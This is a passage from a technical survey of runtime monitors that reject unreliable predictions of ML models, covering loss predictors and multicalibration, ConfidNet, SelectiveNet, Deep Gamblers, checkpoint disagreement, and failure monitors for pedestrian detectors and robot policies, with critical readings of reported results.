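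In the daylight and dusk example, if the base model gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 on all 600 images, its self-estimate of the loss is 0.0475 for each one. The true expected loss is 0.0115 in daylight and 0.2275 at dusk. A loss predictor that outputs these two values has an advantage of about 0.0065 over the self-estimate.

Multicalibration means calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. Gollakota and colleagues measure its failure with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of weight functions, each of which gives every input a weight between $-1$ and 1:

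$$\text{MCE} = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big|\, \mathbb{E}[(y - p(x))\, c(x)] \,\big|$$

A weight of 1 on all 600 images gives zero because the base model is right on average. A weight of 1 at dusk and 0 in daylight gives $\tfrac{1}{6} \times (0.75 - 0.95) \approx -0.033$, which reveals the error at dusk. One sixth is the share of images taken at dusk, so a small group contributes little even if the base model is badly wrong about it.

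An identity connects losses with calibration. For the squared loss it is

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p)$$

The left side is the error of the self-estimate, and the right side is the calibration error on the same example multiplied by a known factor. Anything that helps to predict one therefore helps to predict the other. The theorem has two directions:

- **From advantage to violation.** If a loss predictor has advantage $\alpha$, then its difference from the self-estimate, multiplied by $1-2p$, is a weight function that exposes a multicalibration error of at least $\alpha/2$.
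- **From violation to advantage.** Suppose a function $\delta(x)$ between $-1$ and 1, multiplied by $1-2p$, exposes a multicalibration error of $\beta$. Adding $\beta\,\delta(x)$ to the self-estimate then gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least $\beta^2$.

The square makes the guarantee weak for small violations. For example, a multicalibration error of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001. The theorem also covers other bounded, proper losses, with a different factor in place of $1-2p$. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is proper but unbounded, so the theorem covers it only if the model's probabilities are kept a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

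The factor $1-2p$ also creates a blind spot at $p = 0.5$. The squared loss there is 0.25 whichever label is correct, so the self-estimate is exact even if 90% of the labels are 1. A monitor shouldn't miss many dangerous errors as a result, because a confidence threshold already rejects predictions near 0.5. But it can miss false rejections, since some of those predictions may be quite reliable.

### What the second model needs to see

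The theorem applies to loss predictors with different amounts of information. A loss predictor given only the base model's probability can find only failures of ordinary calibration. If it is also given the input, it can find failures within subgroups, such as the dusk images. It can also use representations, which are features computed from the input. These may come from inside the base model, like the activations that Srinivasan and Nordström used to detect bad camera positions, or from outside it, like another model's features or a human expert's notes.

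A model's internal representations can help a small monitor that may be unable to compute them from the input, though they contain no information that the input lacks. Outside information can help however good the base model is. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that screens X-rays with a model it bought. The hospital also has the patient's history and a doctor's observations, which the model never received, so a loss predictor that uses them could estimate the loss better than the model does, even if the model makes perfect use of the X-ray.

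These levels help explain why the traffic-sign monitor of Scholz and colleagues did so poorly. It received only the image, so it had no self-estimate to start from. Gollakota and colleagues give their loss predictor the base model's probability as well as the input, so it only has to learn corrections to the self-estimate.

The theorem also applies to networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its loss. If the loss output predicts loss much better than the self-estimate does, the prediction output has a flaw that further training could reduce. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that developers should want the loss output to have little advantage by the end of training. For a team that cannot change the base model, a large advantage is useful because it means a monitor can improve on the model's self-estimate.

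Their experiments used two public tabular datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on bank marketing. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor, and measured calibration in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the base model was more poorly calibrated on its worst subgroup. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, the advantage was also larger in the worse-calibrated subgroups. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible in every subgroup.

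These results fit the theorem, but they are weaker evidence that loss predictors help with rejection. A loss predictor can gain an advantage just by correcting overconfidence that affects all inputs alike, which doesn't change which inputs a monitor should reject first. The models with large advantages were poorly calibrated overall, so simple recalibration might have captured part of the gain.

### How far is confidence from an ideal ranking?

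For rejection, the order of the inputs matters more than the accuracy of the predicted losses. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a score falls short of an ideal ranking that puts every error last. At each coverage, the gap is the accuracy of the predictions the ideal ranking would accept minus the accuracy of those the score accepts. The average gap over all coverages equals the score's AURC minus the ideal ranking's AURC. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, that is 0.028 minus 0.005, or 0.023.

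They attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise:** some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong.
- **Model limits:** the base model makes errors that the best possible classifier would avoid.
- **Ranking error:** the score accepts inputs with a higher probability of error than some it rejects.
- **Sampling error:** a finite test set gives an inexact measurement, with an error that shrinks with the square root of its size.
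- **Optimisation and shift:** training stops short of the best parameters, or the data in use differ from the training data.

Rabanser and Papernot call this an error budget and prove that the gap is at most the sum of the five terms. The terms can add up to more than the gap, so they are more useful for finding its causes than for measuring how much each cause contributes. In the example of 600 images, with 100 rejected at random, 5% of the predictions that confidence accepts are wrong. The ideal ranking would accept only correct predictions, so the gap is 5 percentage points. Recognising dusk would raise the accuracy from 95% to 99%, so the ranking error is 4 points. Every accepted error also counts as either label noise or a model limit, which adds 5 points. The sum is 9 points because the bad ranking also inflates the terms for label noise and model limits.

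A loss predictor can reduce the ranking error and learn where label noise or the base model's weaknesses make errors likely, but it cannot remove that noise or improve the base model's predictions.

### Why rescaling barely changes the ranking

Recalibration usually keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't change which ones a monitor rejects at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all the raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. This never changes the order with two classes, but it can with more, because the highest probability after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of $(-2, -3, -3)$ for one input and $(0, -0.1, -3)$ for another. Raising $T$ from 1 to 3 changes their highest probabilities from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and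 0.428, which reverses the order.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures, but this argument is weak because the order stays reversed at temperatures beyond the tie. Their experiments are better evidence. They trained three networks on CIFAR-100: a small convolutional network (CNN), ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-50. For each, they compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain labels during training and adds an extra class for abstaining. The following results are from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis that contains an earlier version of this work. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, and lower is better for both measures.

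| Base model | Measure | Softmax confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small CNN | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
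| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

For the small CNN, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble removed slightly less of the calibration error but 24% of the gap. It can change how inputs rank by confidence because it averages the probabilities from five networks, which lowers its confidence where they disagree. It also takes five times as much computation. On StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, temperature scaling changed the small CNN's gap from 0.176 to 0.177, while the ensemble reduced it to 0.159.

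Replacing the small CNN with ResNet-18 reduced the CIFAR-100 gap by 62%, far more than any change of score did. Part of this reduction is automatic, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer to rank incorrectly. Rabanser and Papernot saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 59.6% and a gap of 0.107, while the 12-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 74.5% and a gap of 0.082.

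They also split the MMLU questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute the difference to label noise, but disagreement can also mean that a question is hard, so the split doesn't separate label noise from the model's limits.

### Does a loss predictor find anything in practice?

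Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the rest to train a small network that predicted the ResNet's 0-1 loss from its internal features. After each pass through the training data, they measured the loss predictor's advantage over the ResNet's own confidence.

On CIFAR-10, the loss predictor's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for plain softmax confidence and temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On StanfordCars, it grew even more, and only ensembles showed no clear growth. A loss predictor thus seems to help more when there are many classes that are hard to tell apart, and less when the base model is an ensemble.

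Rabanser and Papernot plot the change in the loss predictor's advantage since the first pass, not the advantage itself, so a flat line doesn't show that it had nothing to add. As with the credit and bank data, a gain in squared error could come from better calibration instead of a better ranking of predictions. But the advantage grew under temperature scaling, which makes calibration less likely to be the whole explanation.

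They also claim to prove that the ranking error at any coverage is at most $\sqrt{2A}$, where $A$ is the largest advantage of any loss predictor in a given class. The bound fails at low coverage because the proof drops a factor of one over the coverage. Suppose all inputs have the same confidence, 1% of them are always classified correctly, and the rest are classified correctly 95% of the time. At 1% coverage, the best ranking beats random choice by about 5 percentage points, but the bound is only 0.7 points. The average advantage can therefore be small even when the improvement is large for a small group of inputs.

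### Noise in the labels or ignorance in the model?

A high expected loss can have two causes. The input may not determine the label, in which case no model could do well, or the base model may not have learned something that the input does show. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, separate the two. They call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. For cross-entropy, with true class probabilities $\mu_k$ and model probabilities $p_k$, the split is exact:

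$$\underbrace{-\sum_k \mu_k \ln p_k}_{\text{expected loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k \mu_k \ln \mu_k}_{\text{label noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \mu_k \ln \frac{\mu_k}{p_k}}_{\text{model ignorance}}$$

A perfect loss predictor gives two photographs the same score when the base model's expected loss on them is equal, even if the loss has different causes. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that half of the signs that look like it are 30 limits and half are 80 limits. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.69. All of this loss is label noise, since no better answer exists. Another photograph may clearly show a 30 limit, to which the base model also gives 0.5, with the rest spread thinly over the other signs. The expected loss is again 0.69, but all of it comes from what the model hasn't learned, so more training could remove it.

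Like loss-based monitoring, DEUP uses a second model to predict the loss, but it predicts a value instead of a high or low label. Lahlou and colleagues then subtract an estimate of the label noise and use the remainder as their estimate of the model's ignorance.

Estimating the noise is the hard part. If the labels are known to have no noise, the estimate is zero. If researchers can measure the same input repeatedly, as in many biological experiments, they can estimate the noise from the variation between results. Otherwise, Lahlou and colleagues subtract nothing and use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of ignorance. Most image collections have one label per picture, so an engineer usually can't separate noise from ignorance without paying for more labels.

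The best score for deciding which predictions to reject is the whole expected loss, whatever its cause. If the noise were subtracted, the blurred photograph would score 0 and the clear one 0.69, so the monitor would accept a prediction that is wrong half the time and reject one that is correct. Separating noise from ignorance is useful for deciding how to reduce the errors, because collecting more training images helps with ignorance but not with blur. Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP mainly for systems that choose which data to collect next.

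Their work also shows that an ensemble looks certain when all its networks make the same mistake, because they agree with one another. A loss predictor trained on actual losses can still learn that such inputs lead to errors, provided the held-out data include some of them.

In their image experiment, Lahlou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. They set the noise to zero, so the score was a predicted loss. The second model received only an estimate of how common similar images were in the training data and an uncertainty score from another method, not the images themselves. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on the house numbers was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. Both methods distinguished house numbers from familiar images equally well. Since every prediction on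 a house number is wrong, the correlation doesn't show whether the score can separate correct from wrong predictions on familiar images, as a monitor must in normal use.

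## How else can losses and past errors be turned into a rejection score?

Scholz and colleagues trained their traffic-sign monitor to predict only whether the loss on each image was high or low. Other methods use more of the information in the losses, or deliberately create errors to give a monitor more training examples. Some train the classifier itself to abstain, without a separate monitor.

### ConfidNet

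Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a small network called ConfidNet to predict the true class probability $p_c$, which is the probability a classifier assigns to the correct class. They chose this target because the highest softmax probability, being the largest output, is often high even when the prediction is wrong. In that case, the true class probability can't exceed one half and is usually much lower.

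Since $p_c = e^{-L}$, the target is a transformed cross-entropy loss, and it keeps differences between losses that would disappear if they were only labelled high or low. Very large losses all map to targets close to zero, which stops a few extreme errors from dominating the training.

The method has four steps.

1. Train the base model in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. Feed the features from its second-to-last layer into ConfidNet, a stack of five fully connected layers with a single output $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1.
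3. Train ConfidNet to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true class probability, averaged over $N$ labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat c(x_i) - p_c(x_i)\big)^2$$

4. Copy the base model's feature layers and train the copy together with ConfidNet at a lower learning rate. The original layers stay frozen, so the predictions don't change.

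At runtime the system rejects a prediction when $\hat c(x)$ falls below a threshold. Unlike the traffic-sign monitor, ConfidNet starts from features the base model has already learned. The fourth step improves results modestly but roughly doubles the computation, because the copied layers must run alongside the originals.

For a single example, $p_c$ and the loss contain the same information, but their averages can rank inputs differently. A network trained with squared error learns to predict the average of its target over similar inputs. In the earlier two-class example, a perfect loss predictor would reject the prediction with 0.99 confidence and 85% accuracy sooner than the one with 0.60 confidence and 80% accuracy. The average true class probability is 0.84 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so a perfect ConfidNet would reject the second sooner, which is the better order if only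 the predicted class matters. But ConfidNet can also reject a reliable prediction because it is underconfident. If the second prediction were right 99% of the time, its average true class probability would rise only to 0.60, and ConfidNet would still reject it before the first.

Corbière and colleagues also tried a target without this weakness, the true class probability divided by the highest probability:

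$$p_c^{\,r} = \frac{p_c}{\max_k p_k}$$

This ratio is 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every wrong one. It is harder to learn because it varies only among the wrong predictions.

### What ConfidNet gained

The main measure in these experiments is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which shows how well the monitor finds errors. Precision is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that the monitor rejected. Both vary with the rejection threshold, and better scores have a higher AUPR. A random score has an AUPR equal to the base model's error rate, so values from different datasets are not comparable.

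The table gives the AUPR for six combinations of dataset and network. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the base model assigns a class to every pixel. The last two columns differ in whether ConfidNet learned from the base model's training set or from 10% of the data that the base model had not seen.

| Dataset and base model | Highest softmax probability | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set |
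|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70% | 57.34% | 33.41% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05% | 43.94% | 34.22% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.18% | 50.72% | 47.96% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36% | 49.94% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99% | 73.68% | 73.85% |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53% | 50.28% | 50.15% |

ConfidNet beat the highest softmax probability in all six cases when it learned from the training set. The gain was largest on MNIST, where the base models make few errors, and ranged from 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points elsewhere. The difference is smaller on other measures. On CIFAR-10, the chance of ranking a random correct prediction above a random wrong one rose only from 91.5% to 92.1%.

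Such a gain could be due to luck in a single training run, so Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, averaged results over five runs on the digit and CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the AUPR rose from 48.4% to 53.7%, with a spread of less than one point between runs, and the AURC fell by 7%, from 0.0127 to 0.0118. On SVHN, the change in AURC was smaller than the spread between runs.

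On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet lowered the AURC from 0.113 to 0.108, but a method that runs the base model repeatedly with random units switched off reached 0.101. Most of that lead came from averaging the repeated runs, which made the predictions themselves more accurate, rather than from better ranking. When the AURC of a perfect ranking is subtracted, the two methods score almost the same, with 0.046 for the repeated runs and 0.047 for ConfidNet.

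ConfidNet also did better on CIFAR-10 when it learned true class probabilities than when it learned whether each prediction was right or wrong, although in theory the second target is the right one for a system that uses only the predicted class. Training on right-or-wrong labels lowered its AUPR by two points, to 48.0%, and a loss that directly rewards ranking correct predictions above wrong ones lowered it to 44.0%. Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in the true class probability. A correct prediction with $p_c = 0.55$ was nearly an error, so the monitor can learn from it, which helps when real errors are scarce.

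The results for the ratio fit this explanation. The ratio did slightly worse than the plain true class probability on CIFAR-10 (48.8% against 49.9%) and slightly better on CamVid (51.4% against 50.5%), where every pixel is an example and the monitor sees many more errors. These comparisons all come from the paper that introduced ConfidNet, and later re-tests by other groups were less favourable.

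### Which images should the monitor learn from?

ConfidNet did better with the base model's own training set in five of the six cases, although Scholz and colleagues insisted on images that the base model had not been trained on. With these held-out images, ConfidNet did worse than the highest softmax probability on both MNIST networks and on SVHN.

Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors in each set. On MNIST, the base models were more than 97% accurate on both the training and held-out images. The training set was nine times as large, so it contained roughly nine times as many errors. Holding out more images would have supplied more errors but left fewer images for training the base model.

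CIFAR-100 was the exception. The base model was 95.6% accurate on its training images and 66.0% accurate on the held-out ones. The dataset has 50,000 labelled training images, so a split of 45,000 and 5,000 would give about 2,000 training errors and 1,700 held-out errors. With similar numbers of errors, the two versions of ConfidNet performed almost equally well. The held-out version was 0.17 points ahead in the first paper and 0.27 points ahead in the second, which is less than the spread between runs. These results give little sign that errors on unseen images are better for training the monitor, although one might expect them to be because they resemble the errors that occur at runtime.

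The same count supports Scholz and colleagues' decision. Their 7,840 held-out traffic signs probably contained about 750 errors. The other 31,000 or so images would have contained as many only if the base model misclassified 2.4% of them after being trained on them. An engineer can make this choice for a new system by counting the errors in both sets. A large network that has memorised its training data makes almost no errors on it, and if the network is also accurate on new images, the held-out set will contain few errors as well. Corbière and colleagues name this shortage as a limitation of their method and suggest creating errors artificially, for instance by distorting images heavily.

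### Creating errors on purpose

Gupta and Carlone (2020), in *Online Monitoring for Neural Network Based Monocular Pedestrian Pose Estimation*, created errors by corrupting the base model's outputs. The base model, GraphCMR, produces a three-dimensional mesh of a person's body from a photograph. It has no softmax probabilities, so engineers can't use a confidence threshold. Every mesh is also off by some amount, so the loss varies in size instead of marking each output right or wrong.

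Their monitor, ATOM, receives the photograph in grey, the outline of the predicted body, the predicted joint positions and the camera settings that GraphCMR estimated. It predicts four losses at once: how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, the average error in the joint positions, a second pose error, and the error in the surface of the mesh. Its training minimises the mean squared error

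$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the actual loss on example $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is ATOM's prediction. Gupta and Carlone trained ATOM on half of GraphCMR's test data, used 10% for validation and kept the remaining 40% for the evaluation.

ATOM's training data included extra bad outputs, made by adding Gaussian noise to the body shape and pose in some of the predicted meshes. The true pose was already known, so the loss could be computed again to label these meshes without further annotation. The noise was not chosen to fool the monitor, although ATOM stands for "Adversarially-Trained Online Monitor".

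The noise helped most on unfamiliar data. On PedX, a dataset of pedestrians at city intersections that was not used in training, the correlation between predicted and actual overlap was 0.75 with the noise and 0.46 without it. The outline of the predicted body mattered even more. When Gupta and Carlone removed it from ATOM's inputs, the correlation on PedX dropped to about zero. A monitor evidently judges an output better when it receives that output as an input, which the traffic-sign monitor never did.

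A second monitor, built for comparison, checks GraphCMR's outline against one from a separate network trained to find people in images. On Human3.6M, a set of indoor recordings, rejecting the 20% of outputs with the worst scores reduced the average joint error by 11.1% with ATOM and by 4.9% with the outline check. Rejecting 20% at random would leave the average unchanged. On PedX, the two monitors improved the average overlap by 3.4% and 3.5%.

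The abstract reports larger improvements, 12.5% in average error and 126.5% in worst-case error. The 12.5% is the improvement in the second pose error on Human3.6M, while the 126.5% is the increase in the lowest overlap on PedX. A worst case depends on a single image, so it is an unreliable basis for comparing monitors.

At the University of York and Oxford, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, corrupted the inputs instead. Their base model recognised seven speed-limit signs from the German traffic-sign collection with an accuracy of 98%. They took 4,110 test images and applied five levels of haze combined with five levels of blur. Haze of strength $\epsilon$ blends each pixel $x$ with a fog colour $C$:

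$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

This gave 25 versions of the test set, or 102,750 images. For each version, with haze level $h$ and blur level $b$, they measured the base model's accuracy:

$$A(h,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{h,b}) = y_i\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Every image in a version then received the same label. Fifteen versions had an accuracy of at least 70%, which meant the car could drive normally. Seven were between 40% and 70%, which meant it should lower its top speed, and three were below 40%, which meant it should stop or hand over to a person. A second network learned to assign images to these three levels with 92% accuracy.

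This monitor estimates how reliable the base model is in the current conditions, but it doesn't identify which individual predictions are wrong. An image with thick haze gets the label for stopping even if the base model reads the sign correctly, and a clear image gets the label for normal driving even if the base model makes a confident mistake. The monitor is therefore better suited to decisions such as how fast to drive, which should not change with every image, than to rejecting single predictions.

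The 92% is also hard to interpret. A monitor that always chose normal driving would be right about 60% of the time, and Vardal and colleagues did not compare theirs with a confidence threshold or any other monitor. They shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the training set probably contained near-copies of most test images, showing the same sign with a different amount of haze or blur.

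### Training the classifier to abstain

All the monitors so far leave the base model as it is. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains a classifier and its rejection rule together. The network has a shared body and separate output layers, called heads. The prediction head $f$ names the class, and the selection head $g$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to accept the input. During training, the coverage and the selective risk are

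$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} g(x_i), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the prediction head's cross-entropy loss on example $i$. If training minimised $R$ alone, the selection head could accept a handful of easy images and ignore the rest. The designer therefore sets a target coverage $c$, and the full loss penalises any shortfall:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big[R + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \phi)^2\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

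The weight $\lambda$ controls how strictly the network must meet the target. With $\lambda = 32$, a target of 80% and a current coverage of 70%, the penalty is $32 \times 0.1^2 = 0.32$. The last term is the loss of an auxiliary head $h$, which classifies every image, including those the selection head would reject. Without it, the shared body would learn only from the accepted images and could overfit them. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts, and engineers discard the auxiliary head after training.

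The derivative of $R$ shows what the selection head learns:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial g(x_i)} = \frac{\ell_i - R}{\sum_j g(x_j)}$$

Training SelectiveNet raises the selection head's output $g$ for examples whose loss is below the current selective risk and lowers it for those above. SelectiveNet therefore closely resembles loss-based monitoring, with a loss threshold that moves during training. It also has the same problem of too few errors. Once the network fits its training images well, the losses are all near zero, so the selection head has little left to learn from.

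Unlike an add-on monitor, joint training lets the network specialize in the cases it will accept, but only for one target coverage. Engineers can adjust the threshold on $g$ afterwards, but a very different coverage requires training a new network.

*Deep Gamblers* (2019) needs only one extra output. The softmax has $n$ outputs for the classes and one more, $p_0$, for abstaining. The idea comes from betting on a horse race. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve that it keeps. A bet on the correct class pays $o$ times the amount, bets on other classes are lost, and the reserve comes back unchanged. The loss is minus the logarithm of what the network has after the race:

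$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\big(o\,p_c + p_0\big)$$

The payoff $o$ lies between 1 and the number of classes. If it were higher, betting equally on every class would guarantee a profit, so the reserve would be unnecessary.

With a payoff of 2, if the most likely class has a true probability $\mu$ above one half, the ideal network bets $2\mu - 1$ on it and reserves $2(1-\mu)$. At $\mu = 0.9$ it reserves 0.2, and at $\mu = 0.6$ it reserves 0.8. The reserve is twice the probability of error, so it ranks these inputs in the best possible order for rejection. If no class has a probability above one half, the ideal network reserves everything, and the score can't distinguish among such inputs. The network bets more when the payoff is higher.

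At runtime the system rejects inputs with a large abstention output $p_0$. The same trained network works with any rejection threshold, which makes *Deep Gamblers* more flexible than SelectiveNet, though the designer must still choose the payoff $o$. A low payoff can also stall training, because an untrained network gets the lowest loss by abstaining on every input. Starting with a period of ordinary cross-entropy training avoids this.

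### Disagreement among checkpoints

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, needed neither a new loss nor a second network. Engineers usually save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. At runtime, all the checkpoints classify the new input, and the score depends on when they stopped disagreeing with the final network. With checkpoints $f_1, \dots, f_T$, of which $f_T$ is the final network, this is

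$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\max\{\,t : f_t(x) \neq f_T(x)\,\}$$

with $s(x) = 0$ if they never disagreed. Suppose there are 50 checkpoints. On a clear 30 km/h sign, the last disagreement is at checkpoint 5, so the score is 0.10. A blurred sign switches between 30 and 80 until checkpoint 46 and scores 0.92, so the system rejects it first. A smoother variant adds up all the disagreements and gives later ones more weight:

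$$s(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\frac{t}{T}\Big)^{k}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x) \neq f_T(x)\big]$$

A larger $k$ makes the score depend more on the end of training.

This method does not train on labelled errors, so it avoids ConfidNet's shortage of them. It works with any classifier whose training checkpoints still exist, but a model bought from a supplier usually comes without them. Running 50 networks instead of one takes much more computation, though engineers can use fewer checkpoints. The score also misses errors that safety engineers would most want to catch, those the network settled on early in training and never changed. The checkpoints agree on these wrong answers, so the system accepts them.

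### Pedestrian detectors

In 2026 several groups trained monitors on the internal activations of much larger systems. Object detectors are a natural case for this because they draw a box only around objects they find. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so there is no probability to check.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor called KGFP for the detector YOLOv8. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. One encoder turns the detector's activations into a vector $a$ of 64 numbers, with help from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Another encoder turns DINO's own view of the image into a vector $b$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

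$$s(x) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Training moves the vectors closer together on safe images and further apart on unsafe ones, and the monitor rejects images with a low score. Zimmermann and colleagues contrast this method with that of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (2025), who predicted a network's loss from several measures of how unusual an input is. Zimmermann and colleagues consider such a loss only a proxy for the event that matters, a missed person.

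On everyday photographs from the COCO collection, the detector found 64.3% of the people when the system accepted every image. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 69.1% for the best competing monitor. On drawings, paintings, bad weather and other unfamiliar kinds of image, KGFP barely led, averaging 34.2% against 32.8% for the best competitor.

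The 84.5% applies only to accepted images, and the comparison does not include the share of images each monitor rejected. A crowded scene is more likely to contain at least one missed person, so KGFP could raise the figure partly by rejecting crowded scenes, which a driving system needs to handle.

The labels seem to matter more than the angle. Replacing the cosine with an ordinary classifier on the same features reduced the result only from 84.5% to 83.7%, whereas three monitors trained only on safe images, using the detector's activations, reached about 65%. The detector's activations were still clearly useful, since a classifier trained with the labels but only on DINO's features reached 69.1%. Zimmermann and colleagues did not report a labelled monitor that used only the detector's activations, so it is unclear how much DINO adds.

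A result for an ordinary image classifier needs more caution. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a monitor on frequency patterns in a network's activations on CIFAR-10. On average, it ranked a wrong prediction as riskier than a correct one 79% of the time. The three training runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one was no better than chance. The highest softmax probability scored only 50.5% in this test, which suggests a problem with the test, since Corbière and colleagues measured 91.5% for the same baseline on the same dataset with a different network.

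### Robot policies

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Their errors unfold over many steps, and a useful monitor has to raise the alarm before a failure such as dropping a cup.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a monitor called VLA-TuG on the activations of two such models. At each step $t$, a recurrent network summarises all the activations $e_1, \dots, e_t$ so far in a state $u_t$, and a small network $g$ turns this into a failure score:

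$$u_t = \text{LSTM}(e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad s_t = \sigma\big(g(u_t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The training labels came from Gemini, a Google model, which marked when each failure began in videos of the robot. Podolinsky and colleagues trained only on the steps before that point. They reasoned that training on later steps would teach the monitor to recognize attempts that had already failed, when it needs to recognize a failure in progress.

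Their measure plots the share of failures caught in time against the share of successful attempts that set off an alarm. The score is the area under this curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 100. Random alarms would score about 20 at most. The table gives results on tasks that were not used to train the monitors. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues (2025), also uses activations and has two versions. The Mahalanobis baseline measures whether an activation is closer to past failures or past successes.

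| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, policy π0.5 | 47.9 | 40.2 (Mahalanobis) |
| LIBERO-10, policy GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 (SAFE-LSTM) |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 42.3 (SAFE-MLP) |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 46.2 (SAFE-MLP) |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 (SAFE-LSTM) |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 (SAFE-LSTM) |

VLA-TuG led in four of the six settings, but by a large margin in only two. The improvement of up to 30% reported in the abstract is for new skills, where the score rose from 30.1 to 39.0. On the real robot, neither monitor did much better than chance.

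Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoided the need for failures altogether. They recorded a robot policy's activations $z_t$ during successful attempts and fitted a linear function that estimates what fraction of the task remains. For an attempt that takes $T$ steps, the correct answer at step $t$ is $1 - t/T$. At runtime the score compares this estimate with the fraction that would normally remain:

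$$s_t = \big(w^\top z_t + b\big) - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\Big)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ define the linear function, and $\bar T$ is the average length of a successful attempt. If that average is 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot has fallen behind.

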